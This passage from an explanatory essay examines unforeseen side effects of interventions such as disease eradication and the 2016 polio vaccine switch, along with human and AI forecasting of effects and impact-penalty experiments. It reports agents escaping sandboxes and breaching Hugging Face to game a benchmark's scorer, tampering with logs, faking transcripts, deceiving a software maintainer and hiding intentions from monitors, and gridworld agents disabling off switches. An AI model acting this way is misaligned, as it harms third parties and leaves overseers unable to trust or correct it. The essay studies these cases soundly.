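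Tanaland is not a small model of the DDT campaigns or the Green Revolution, because a simulation contains only the side effects its designer put in. Dörner assumed that a better-fed population keeps growing until it starves, but Gollin and colleagues found that in real countries births fell as harvests rose. A player who expected births to fall would have lost the game. The volunteers were also mostly amateurs with a few hours to spend, and no adviser or angry farmer could interrupt them. Real planners probably share the players' habits of judging a policy by its early results and underestimating things that build up slowly.

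### People forecasting experiments

Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a research proposal, distinguishes state forecasts, which are about what the world will be like (such as who will win an election), from impact forecasts, which are about the difference an action makes compared with a baseline without it. Predictions of side effects are impact forecasts, which are harder to check because nobody observes the baseline. Randomised experiments can approximate it. If chance decides which villages get a new school, the villages without one show roughly what would have happened in the others had they not got one.

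*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) contains the largest collection of such forecasts. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers posted 100 projects on a public platform before the results were out, and people made 53,298 forecasts about them. Results are available for 66 of the projects. The average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger, but forecasters expected the interventions to work better than they did. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the particular field made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

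Gulzar and Sonnet found the same optimism in doctoral students, professors and policy practitioners who predicted the results of a field trial. They told some of the forecasters, chosen at random, that a pilot had found no effect, but this hardly changed their predictions. This suggests that planners may not revise their expectations much after an early warning.

General training seems to improve predictions. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Lergetporer, Potrafke and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a 3,133-person experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate than the economists. They improved when the researchers gave them a sensible number to start from or paid them for accuracy, but the economists were still much more accurate.

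Long-run effects are more relevant to eradicating a disease, but there is much less evidence about how well people predict them. In one experiment, 511 people made 25,980 forecasts about seven randomised trials that had measured effects at least five years later. Experienced forecasters and academics both beat lay people, and experienced forecasters did best on the main measure. But neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Past long-range forecasts cannot supply the missing evidence. Open Philanthropy points out that the people who made them seldom stated how confident they were, and that there is usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with.

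### AI models forecasting experiments

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are trained on a great deal of social science, so they might be good at predicting an intervention's effects. But they might also just repeat results from their training data. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how different Americans would answer each version of a survey, and the difference between versions was its forecast. The correlation between the forecasts and the real effects was 0.85, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line. Human forecasters did no better. For studies that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

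The published version of the study (*Nature*, 2026) reports that GPT-4's forecasts were systematically too large. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because a forecaster who predicted every effect at twice its real size would still have a perfect correlation. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar correlation for GPT-4 on one complicated experiment (0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts). The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so this ability arrived quite suddenly.

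The most demanding test so far is by Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. She used 1,459 questions about 36 economics papers, most of them reporting randomised trials, whose authors had registered their plans in advance. Each model read the plan and forecast the size of the effects. She took several precautions against leaked results:

- The papers first appeared in 2026, after the date at which the model's knowledge ended.
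- The models had no access to the internet.
- She searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and excluded papers that had any.
- The models had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers she kept, but did for some of those she had excluded.
- She removed the papers that a model had predicted best, up to about half the sample. The forecasts for the remaining papers still beat the benchmark.

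The newest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which would be 0.8 points on an exam where pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 15 points. Most of the real effects were also small, which made a low error easier to achieve. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. Astra's average squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 39% lower than that rule's and 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero.

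Vivalt also compared the models' predictions with predictions from a reference class. In an older collection of trials, she left out one paper at a time and predicted its result from all the other papers on the same intervention and outcome, such as the effect of cash grants on school enrolment. The median error was 0.093. The two sets of papers differ, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it suggests that a detailed description of a new intervention can be more useful for prediction than a few past cases with the same name. The models were also fairly good at judging their own uncertainty. She asked each model for a range with an 80% chance of containing the result, and for five of the six models the range contained it 75–83% of the time.

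Other results suggest that the models do worse at predicting interactions, in which one effect depends on another, as when fertiliser did more for short wheat than for tall wheat. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants, it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. The side effects of a large intervention often depend on such combinations. In a test on published field experiments, GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time, but according to *Simulating Public Opinion* it did worse on studies about gender and on those done outside Western countries.

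Models also seem to overestimate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The individual answers looked about as realistic as those of ordinary statistical models trained on real answers, but the estimated effects of the messages were about twice as far off. The errors were largest for actions. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action among real participants, but 0.39 among the people one model simulated. The language models were small and already outdated, and they were acting as respondents instead of reading a research plan, so newer ones may do better. Still, anyone who used such a simulation to predict how farmers or patients would act in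 response to a campaign would be relying on the kind of estimate that had the largest errors.

There seems to be no published test in which AI models predicted a public policy's side effects, or its effects many years later, before anyone knew them, though the literature is scattered and one may exist. The paper with the closest title, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), is about what else changes when someone modifies a language model.

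### Estimating an effect and thinking of it

In all of the forecasting studies, somebody had already chosen the outcome to predict. Vivalt's questions, for example, came from plans in which economists had named what they would measure. If a government scientist had asked a panel in 1945 how much DDT would thin the eggshells of peregrine falcons, the panel might have given a poor answer, but the question would have been more useful than any forecast because it would have led somebody to examine the eggs.

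People are bad at noticing what is missing from a list. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Some people got a version that left out several major causes. They should have added the missing causes' full share to "all other problems", but they added much less. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. The British geologists who tested Bangladesh's groundwater for many elements but not arsenic were also working from an incomplete list, and a long list can make a search feel complete.

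A language model can list a hundred possible side effects in a minute, so it might help with prediction. Its lists are hard to score, though. A model that lists 500 effects will include most of those that occur, but a ministry can't investigate 500. A fair test must limit the length of the list or count false warnings as well as correct ones. It must also use interventions whose effects are still unknown. Asking a current model to predict the side effects of ending smallpox tests its memory, because its training data covers mpox. A model trained only on texts from before 1967 would avoid this problem but have much less to learn from, and finding out how well today's models predict the effects of today's interventions would still take decades.

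### Which side effects people can predict

The tests give most support to predictions about effects that somebody has named, that resemble things people have measured many times, and that appear within a few years. Some effects of the means are like this. Doctors knew the rate of complications from the smallpox vaccine, and a developer can estimate the noise of a road. But other effects depended on something nobody had looked for, like the arsenic, or something science hadn't yet discovered, like the hepatitis C virus. Accurate predictions of road noise aren't evidence that people or AI models can predict effects of this second kind.

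The effects of an intervention's success are easier to name because they follow from its aim. For example, fewer deaths mean more people, at least at first. It is harder to predict how large the effect will be, or even its direction after a generation, because parents may respond by having fewer children.

The tests are least reassuring about response effects. Experts identified several of the important ones in advance, including resistant mosquitoes and the loss of immunity to monkeypox. But the behavior of Dörner's players suggests that people expect slow changes to stay slow, and forecasters of real trials barely changed their forecasts after bad results from a pilot. The trials that AI models have predicted well contain few response effects. Like the regional studies of malaria and the Green Revolution, these trials miss any change that reaches both of the groups they compare, such as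 the spread of a resistant mosquito.

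## What AI agents do beyond their task, in experiments and in use

People eradicated smallpox only once, so nobody can check how often that campaign would have had the same side effects. An AI agent can attempt the same task hundreds of times while researchers record what it does. Researchers first did this to test impact penalties on simple agents in games, and now do it with language models that operate real computers.

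### Penalised agents in small grids

The main experiments with penalties for side effects date from 2018 to 2020, and their agents could do far less than today's. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) put their agents in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. An agent moves one square at a time and learns by trial and error which actions earn points.

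The relative reachability penalty is the fraction of states that the agent can no longer reach, where a state is one complete arrangement of the agent and the objects in the room. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a room has 100 states. If the agent pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and this puts 60 states out of reach, the penalty is 0.6. If it pushes the box sideways and loses only 10 states, the penalty is 0.1. Under an older rule, the penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. The agent can't return after either push, so both received the maximum penalty, and agents trained with this rule took the shortest route and left the box in the corner. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and kept the box movable. So did agents with attainable utility preservation, which penalises any change in how well the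 agent could pursue other goals.

Other rooms tested the choice of baseline. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, both newer measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. In another room, the agent earned points for rescuing a vase from a belt before it fell off the end and broke. When the baseline was a world in which the agent did nothing and the vase broke, five of the eight versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect its points and put the vase back on the belt.

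This is a small-scale version of the agent that vaccinates people and then pushes the death rate back up, and the agents learned it without prompting. An agent with no penalty did almost perfectly in the vase room, so the penalty caused the harm. Resetting the baseline at every step removed both problems, though it causes other problems, as the unfinished nuclear plant showed.

The team also gave agents the chance to disable their own off switch. With the do-nothing baseline, agents under the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties disabled the switch when only lost abilities were penalised, but not when gains were penalised too. But penalising gains also discourages an agent from improving anything.

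Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights for each room and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what they really wanted, which the agent never saw. That is reasonable in a game, but nobody can repeat a malaria eradication campaign eight times to find the right weight.

### Future tasks and a larger game

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* replaced the penalty with a bonus. The agent earns extra points if, after finishing its task, it could still do another task that it doesn't know yet. It gets credit only for tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing, so it gains nothing by saving the sushi. Without that restriction, it took the sushi every time.

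The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per run. In the puzzles, the agent has to collect coins without getting boxes stuck against the walls.

| What the agent gets a bonus for | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
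| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method performed perfectly wherever it could finish, but it could not finish on a small grid with three boxes. The estimate worked there but still left about one box stuck per run.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to a much larger game, SafeLife. Its grid contains coloured cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. A side effect was any difference between the final green patterns and those that would have existed without the agent.

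Measuring the agent's ability to pursue many other goals would have taken too long, so the team used a single meaningless one. The agent first moved at random while a neural network learned to summarize each view of the game as a single number, and the goal was to raise that number. The agent then lost points for any action that changed how well it could do so. The idea is that damage changes how well an agent can achieve almost any goal, even a meaningless one.

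| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | More |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Fewer |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% more |

These are good results for such a crude goal, but the first was weaker in further runs of the same task on other randomly generated levels, where side effects fell only to just over half. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. A cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, an agent with that penalty usually wandered about and earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation failed in a similar way when the researchers set its weight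 too high, and the agent stopped moving.

### Why the penalties stayed in games

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, warned that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues made progress on this a year later, but in a game with fixed rules.

One obstacle is the amount of calculation, because exact relative reachability compares every state with every other. A SafeLife level has billions of states, which make at least a billion billion pairs. The real world has far more, so an agent would have to rely on estimates, and in the future-task experiment estimates failed to prevent some of the damage.

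The agent also has to know what would have happened if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of this, but nobody has one for the internet, let alone for a country with malaria. These agents also learn by making mistakes. Turner and colleagues point out that their method makes the trained agent safer, but the agent can still do serious damage during training.

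Another problem is that the importance of a change often has little to do with its size. A message that deceives a stranger may alter a few hundred characters on one computer, while a routine software update alters millions. People can tell which is worse because they understand what the message means. There is no strong reason to expect that a single meaningless goal, which was enough to protect green cells, would also protect the stranger from being deceived.

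Researchers still work on impact penalties, such as the self-adjusting weight in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, but the tests that led to the current alarm about AI agents don't measure how much an agent changes the world. Testers tell a language-model agent what its task covers and count a side effect whenever it acts on a file, account or system outside that scope. This is much easier to measure, but an agent that has permission to make enormous changes can make them and record no side effects.

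### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have isolated it from other agents and outside systems.

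The agents left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out why. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, agents had developed a cheat within four hours that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

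According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a digest by the company noze, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them joined the attack. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

The first explanation of the agents' motive seems to have been wrong, or at least incomplete. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but the August investigation concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. In both accounts they broke in to score better on the test, so the breach was an effect of the means they used.

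Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

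OpenAI could have noticed the problem sooner. Its technical report on the incident lists two earlier episodes. In May, agents used an internal software service to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised the same service and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Officials in Sri Lanka had a comparable warning before they stopped spraying DDT.

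The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake. When Chinese officials falsified their harvest figures, economists could use local histories instead, but a transcript is often the main evidence of what an agent did and why.

### A British test on the open internet

Less than two weeks after the breach, something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The testers had given the agents access to the real internet to download tools. They had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour, to measure the models' full abilities.

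AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took actions outside the test's scope that targeted real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21% of the runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to what the models would do elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and messages that an earlier one had left behind.

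In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases only a watchful person prevented it.

The behaviour started on 25 July, but AISI learned of it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents while they worked. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. WHO's committee made much the same mistake with monkeypox. Both decisions may have been reasonable at first, but the conditions they depended on were changing.

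The agents were trying to solve the exercise, and they went beyond it for several reasons. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in runs with adequate instructions, so this can't be the whole explanation. The testers had also not listed everything the agents should leave alone. According to OpenAI, the prompt specified which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI says that nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet against people or not to deceive anyone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

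It is also unclear whether the agents knew that the people were real, and AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. If the agents thought everything was simulated, they were less deceitful than they appear, but approving the code would have had the same effect on the maintainer.

### How common such behaviour is

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI. In July, AISI had already reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability.

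Anthropic has made the broadest search for serious incidents. Its Claude models had been involved in four during tests built by one outside partner, which had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet use and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This suggests that severe cases are rare across everything these models do. But most of those transcripts presumably gave the models no reason to attack anybody, and a Claude model was judging other Claude models.

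After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the targets it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond those targets in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

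Both results can be right, because a developer can train away the failure it knows about and leave a related one in place, much as officials once tested weed-eating insects on crops but not on wild thistles. Part of the increase in AISI's test may also reflect skill, since a model that is better at hacking finds more ways to attack. AISI's targets were simulated, so the rate against real ones might be lower or higher.

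Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that in AISI's testing, Astra still left its scope in a minority of cases when the task spelled the scope out, so unclear instructions do not explain all such behavior. A score of zero in OpenAI's test does not rule out rare failures, which a limited number of trials can easily miss. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

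Such failures may become harder to observe. Testers often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is trying to do. OpenAI found that Astra could hide its intentions from the programs that monitor this reasoning, mostly when testers told it to try. An investigator of the Hugging Face breach, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last.

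OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its tests overall. But the company is judging its own product, and AISI's September result suggests the opposite for at least one kind of violation.

### What no agent has done yet

All of these incidents happened during tests, and the tasks were small. Finding a piece of data in a simulated network changes nothing outside the network, so success itself had no side effects to observe. Almost all the effects that the investigators recorded came from the means the agents used. The main exception is a small response effect, in which later agents in the British test used what an earlier agent had left behind.

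No AI system seems to have directed an intervention on the scale of smallpox eradication so far. AI models help scientists with parts of such work, but people still choose the aims and run the campaigns. If an agent did direct such an intervention, the most important side effects might take decades to appear. The agents' worst behaviour came to light within days or weeks because an intrusion sets off alarms, but no alarm went off as people in central Africa slowly lost their immunity to monkeypox.

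The incidents are still relevant to larger tasks because they suggest that an agent may break rules when the permitted methods don't seem to work. An agent would face that situation many more times while trying to end a disease than in a hacking exercise. Even if only one agent task in 10,000 led to a serious action outside its scope, a campaign of a million separate tasks would produce about 100 such actions. However, the testers had deliberately removed safeguards, and the tasks were about breaking into computers, whereas an agent that orders vaccines has less reason to attack anything.

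None of these tests measures whether a language-model agent will undo the results of its own success. Researchers could test this in a simulation by asking an agent to end an imaginary disease with as little impact as possible, then watching how it treats the survivors. For now, the closest experiment is the one from 2018, in which agents rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt to break.

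## Which side effects to accept, and how to limit the rest

The agent put the vase back on the belt because nobody had specified that a rescued vase was acceptable. When a task is as large as ending a disease, people have to decide which of its many consequences are acceptable, and they disagree about how.

### Four standards

By one standard, net benefit, a side effect is acceptable if the intervention does more good overall than the alternative. The answer depends on the alternative. The tube wells in Bangladesh may have saved more people than the arsenic has killed, compared with leaving villagers to drink from ponds. But they did badly compared with drilling the same wells and testing them for arsenic, so it isn't enough to ask whether they were better than nothing.

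The main objection to adding up gains and losses is that it ignores who gets which. The philosopher John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism, the best-known theory of this kind, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone can reasonably accept a painful operation to live longer, but if a stranger has to bear the pain instead, the patient's longer life doesn't compensate the stranger.

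People who accept this objection usually ask who bears the harm and whether they agreed to it. Egyptians who had injections against schistosomiasis at least stood to benefit from them. Others caught hepatitis C years later, from a dentist who had treated someone infected in the campaign. They gained nothing from the injections and nobody had asked them, so by this standard their infections are harder to justify. But if everyone affected had to agree, one person could block the eradication of malaria, and the people who then caught malaria wouldn't have agreed to that either. In practice governments consent on behalf of their citizens, which is a poor substitute when a government doesn't listen to its citizens.

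The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It treats harm that someone intends, whether as an end or a means, as worse than harm they only foresee. Roughly, a person may cause a harm they foresee but don't intend if the act is otherwise permissible and the good is large enough to justify the harm. One way to apply the doctrine is to ask whether the plan would still work if the harm didn't occur.

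An imaginary agent vaccinates people and then kills some of them to lower its measured impact. The vaccination would work just as well if the vaccine caused no bad reactions, so the reactions are a side effect that a large enough benefit can justify. The killings lower the measured impact only if the people die, so their deaths are a means, and the doctrine of double effect rules them out whatever the point total.

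But philosophers have struggled to say how closely a harm must be tied to the aim before it counts as intended. A defender could say, absurdly, that the agent intends only to bring the death *rate* back to its old level, and that the deaths themselves are a side effect. Other philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, have argued that intentions matter for judging the person rather than for deciding whether the act is permissible. The doctrine could also make planners too comfortable, since they seldom intend the harm they cause.

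All these standards require some idea of the consequences. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost any act changes who will exist centuries later, so the effects we can see may be a tiny part of the total. Lenman thought this was a serious problem for theories that judge acts by their results.

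Hilary Greaves replied in "Cluelessness" (2016) that cases like the bandit's are less troubling than they look. He had no more reason to expect the woman's descendants to do terrible harm than to prevent it, so the unknown effects cancel out when he decides. Greaves was more worried by what she called complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. The Green Revolution is a good example. In 1970 there were sensible reasons to think that more food would speed up population growth, but the best later estimate is that it slowed growth. Even now nobody can say with confidence how the emptied aquifers, the nitrous oxide and the smaller, richer families will add up over several centuries.

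The long-run effects of leaving people hungry are as uncertain as those of intervening, so cluelessness doesn't favour inaction. But if people expect to learn more later, cluelessness is a reason to prefer interventions they can still correct. People who disagree about all four standards can agree, before they start, on limits that keep an intervention correctable. The leaders of the polio campaign did so in detail.

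### The withdrawal of type 2 polio vaccine

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. A vaccinated child can pass this virus to other children, which usually helps because it immunises them too. But the virus occasionally regains its strength and paralyses the vaccinated child or somebody close to them. Where few people are immune, it can also circulate for months and cause outbreaks like those of wild polio.

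Poliovirus has three types. Wild type 2 was last detected in 1999, and experts certified its eradication in 2015. By then the type 2 virus in the vaccine was the only source of type 2 polio. It caused more than 90% of the cases in outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus, according to *OPV Cessation* by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of WHO and other organisations. So over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the vaccine against all three types with one against only types 1 and 3.

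Children born after the switch would have little immunity to type 2, so any virus still circulating could infect more of them each year. To stop an outbreak, health workers would have to use live type 2 vaccine again, which could start the next outbreak. *The risk of type 2 oral polio vaccine use* (McCarthy, Chabot-Couture and colleagues, 2017) called this possible cascade a critical risk. The planners had known for some time that outbreaks might follow. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine*, published in July 2015, gave the growing number of susceptible children as the reason.

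Modellers had also estimated a 94% chance of success if countries responded to outbreaks as recommended (Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan, 2023, *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies*). A month before the switch, Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues (2016, *Characterization of outbreak response strategies and potential vaccine stockpile needs*) estimated a more than 25% chance that the reserve of ready-to-use vaccine would run short. They thought vaccinating against an outbreak could start new ones elsewhere, but failing to contain it might be riskier.

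GPEI had set conditions for going ahead. The table is based on the official review, Molodecky and Sutter's *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (2024).

| Condition | Situation in April 2016 |
|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus eradicated | Met |
| Enough of the new vaccine for every country | Met |
| No persistent type 2 outbreaks | Known ones nearly all over; at least three undetected |
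| At least one dose of injected vaccine in every country's programme | About half the necessary supply |
| A reserve of 750 million doses of type 2 vaccine | 519 million |
| High immunity to type 2 everywhere | Gaps in several countries, and no agreed threshold |
| All the old vaccine collected and destroyed | Most countries checked fewer than 30% of health facilities |

The injected vaccine contains killed virus, which protects a child from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus spreading. GPEI had required this vaccine for the switch but went ahead without it. Under the rule on outbreaks, a persistent outbreak found between March and September 2015 would have delayed the switch by at least a year, but the rule did not cover outbreaks found after September, such as the one Nigeria reported in April 2016.

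At first the switch seemed to have worked. *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine* reports that the share of sewage samples containing type 2 vaccine virus in four high-risk countries fell from 71% to 13% in two months. Roland Sutter, then at WHO, described the result in an article titled *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. In the first two years, type 2 outbreaks occurred in only four countries. Pakistan and Syria stopped theirs quickly with large, repeated vaccination campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not.

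| Year after the switch | Countries with cases | Children paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 7 | 84 |
| Fourth | 21 | 544 |
| Fifth | 24 | More than 1,000 |
| Sixth | 20 | 758 |
| Seventh | 20 | 601 |

The planners had expected about three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that. They were roughly right about how many outbreaks the old vaccine would leave behind, but they had sized the vaccine reserve on the assumption that countries would stop those outbreaks. Manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk because new safety rules restricted who could handle the virus, so the programme couldn't quickly buy more. In mid-2017 the programme halved both the recommended number of vaccination rounds and the number of children in each. Between the third and fourth years, cases rose more than sixfold while the number of doses used stayed at about 110 million. Some countries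 also delayed their campaigns to wait for a new, more stable vaccine.

By May 2024, type 2 outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion fighting them. Sutter, now a consultant, and Natalia Molodecky concluded that "the switch was a failure". They mainly blamed the programme's inability to stop outbreaks and its leaders' failure to see how serious the problem had become. A draft had called the switch "an unqualified failure", Roberts reported in *‘Unqualified failure’ in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed*.

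Molodecky and Sutter compare these 3,300 cases with 318 in the six years or so before the switch, a tenfold rise. That overstates the harm if the alternative was to keep the old vaccine, because the comparison leaves out children whom the vaccine paralysed without starting an outbreak. There were 200 to 400 such cases a year, and type 2 caused up to 38% of them. Over eight years, type 2 would have paralysed roughly 600 to 1,200 children this way, plus about 400 in outbreaks at the old rate. The switch therefore seems to have paralysed two or three times as many children as it spared. This is a rough estimate, since outbreaks might have become more common anyway as countries cut back their vaccination campaigns.

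### Why the limits failed

The 94% forecast assumed four to six vaccination rounds that each reached 80% of the children. In practice countries usually held two, and in some places a round reached only 15%. Thompson and colleagues reran their model from the actual conditions of 2016. Type 2 virus died out by the end of 2026 in 89 of 100 simulations with the recommended rounds, and in 34 of 100 with rounds like the real ones. Even an ideal vaccine that never regained its strength raised the second figure only to 64. If the planners had thought countries were equally likely to manage the recommended rounds or the real ones, their overall estimate should have been about 62% (0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 34%).

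Thompson and Kalkowska had been giving GPEI this kind of advice for years, so they were partly judging their own work. Their result also doesn't show whether anyone could have reached 80% of the children in eastern Congo. But it does suggest that weaker responses didn't save vaccine. On average, the recommended rounds used about half as many doses of type 2 vaccine over the ten years (284 million instead of 576 million), because they stopped outbreaks before they spread.

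The plan also didn't define failure. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues had assumed in their model that countries would bring back the old vaccine after 50,000 cases of paralysis. *Increasing Population Immunity Prior to Globally-Coordinated Cessation of Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* reports that modellers later lowered this threshold to 5,000 for each type of poliovirus. Cases would not have reached either threshold by May 2024, although the switch had clearly failed by then.

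Molodecky and Sutter want the next withdrawal, of types 1 and 3, to have a definition of failure, a review every three months and a final verdict after two years. The two-year verdict seems a mistake, because the 2016 switch still looked promising at that point and the reviewers might well have declared it a success, much as WHO's committee dismissed monkeypox too soon. Their better proposal is that the programme must show, before the next withdrawal, that it can end any persistent outbreak within six months, a test that Nigeria and Congo would have failed early.

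Type 2 outbreaks continue ten years after the switch, though there are fewer of them. WHO reported 183 detections of poliovirus in its African region from January to July 2026, of which 133 were vaccine-derived type 2 (Down To Earth, *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*). The new vaccine has helped but is not perfectly stable. By May 2024 it had given rise to at least 15 new strains, which paralysed 94 children. WHO approved another version in February 2026 to increase the supply (Mondaq, *New Oral Polio Vaccine Type 2 (NOPV2) Prequalified By WHO*).

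### Tracing possible harms of a gene drive

The polio planners had more than 50 years of experience with their vaccine, but nobody has comparable experience with a gene drive, the self-spreading genetic change that Amodei mentioned as a way to end malaria. *Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* (Connolly, Mumford and colleagues, 2021) examines what might go wrong if scientists released one in West Africa. This gene drive targets *Anopheles gambiae*, an important carrier of malaria. Females that inherit two copies are sterile and can't bite. In caged mosquitoes, the change spread quickly and shrank the populations.

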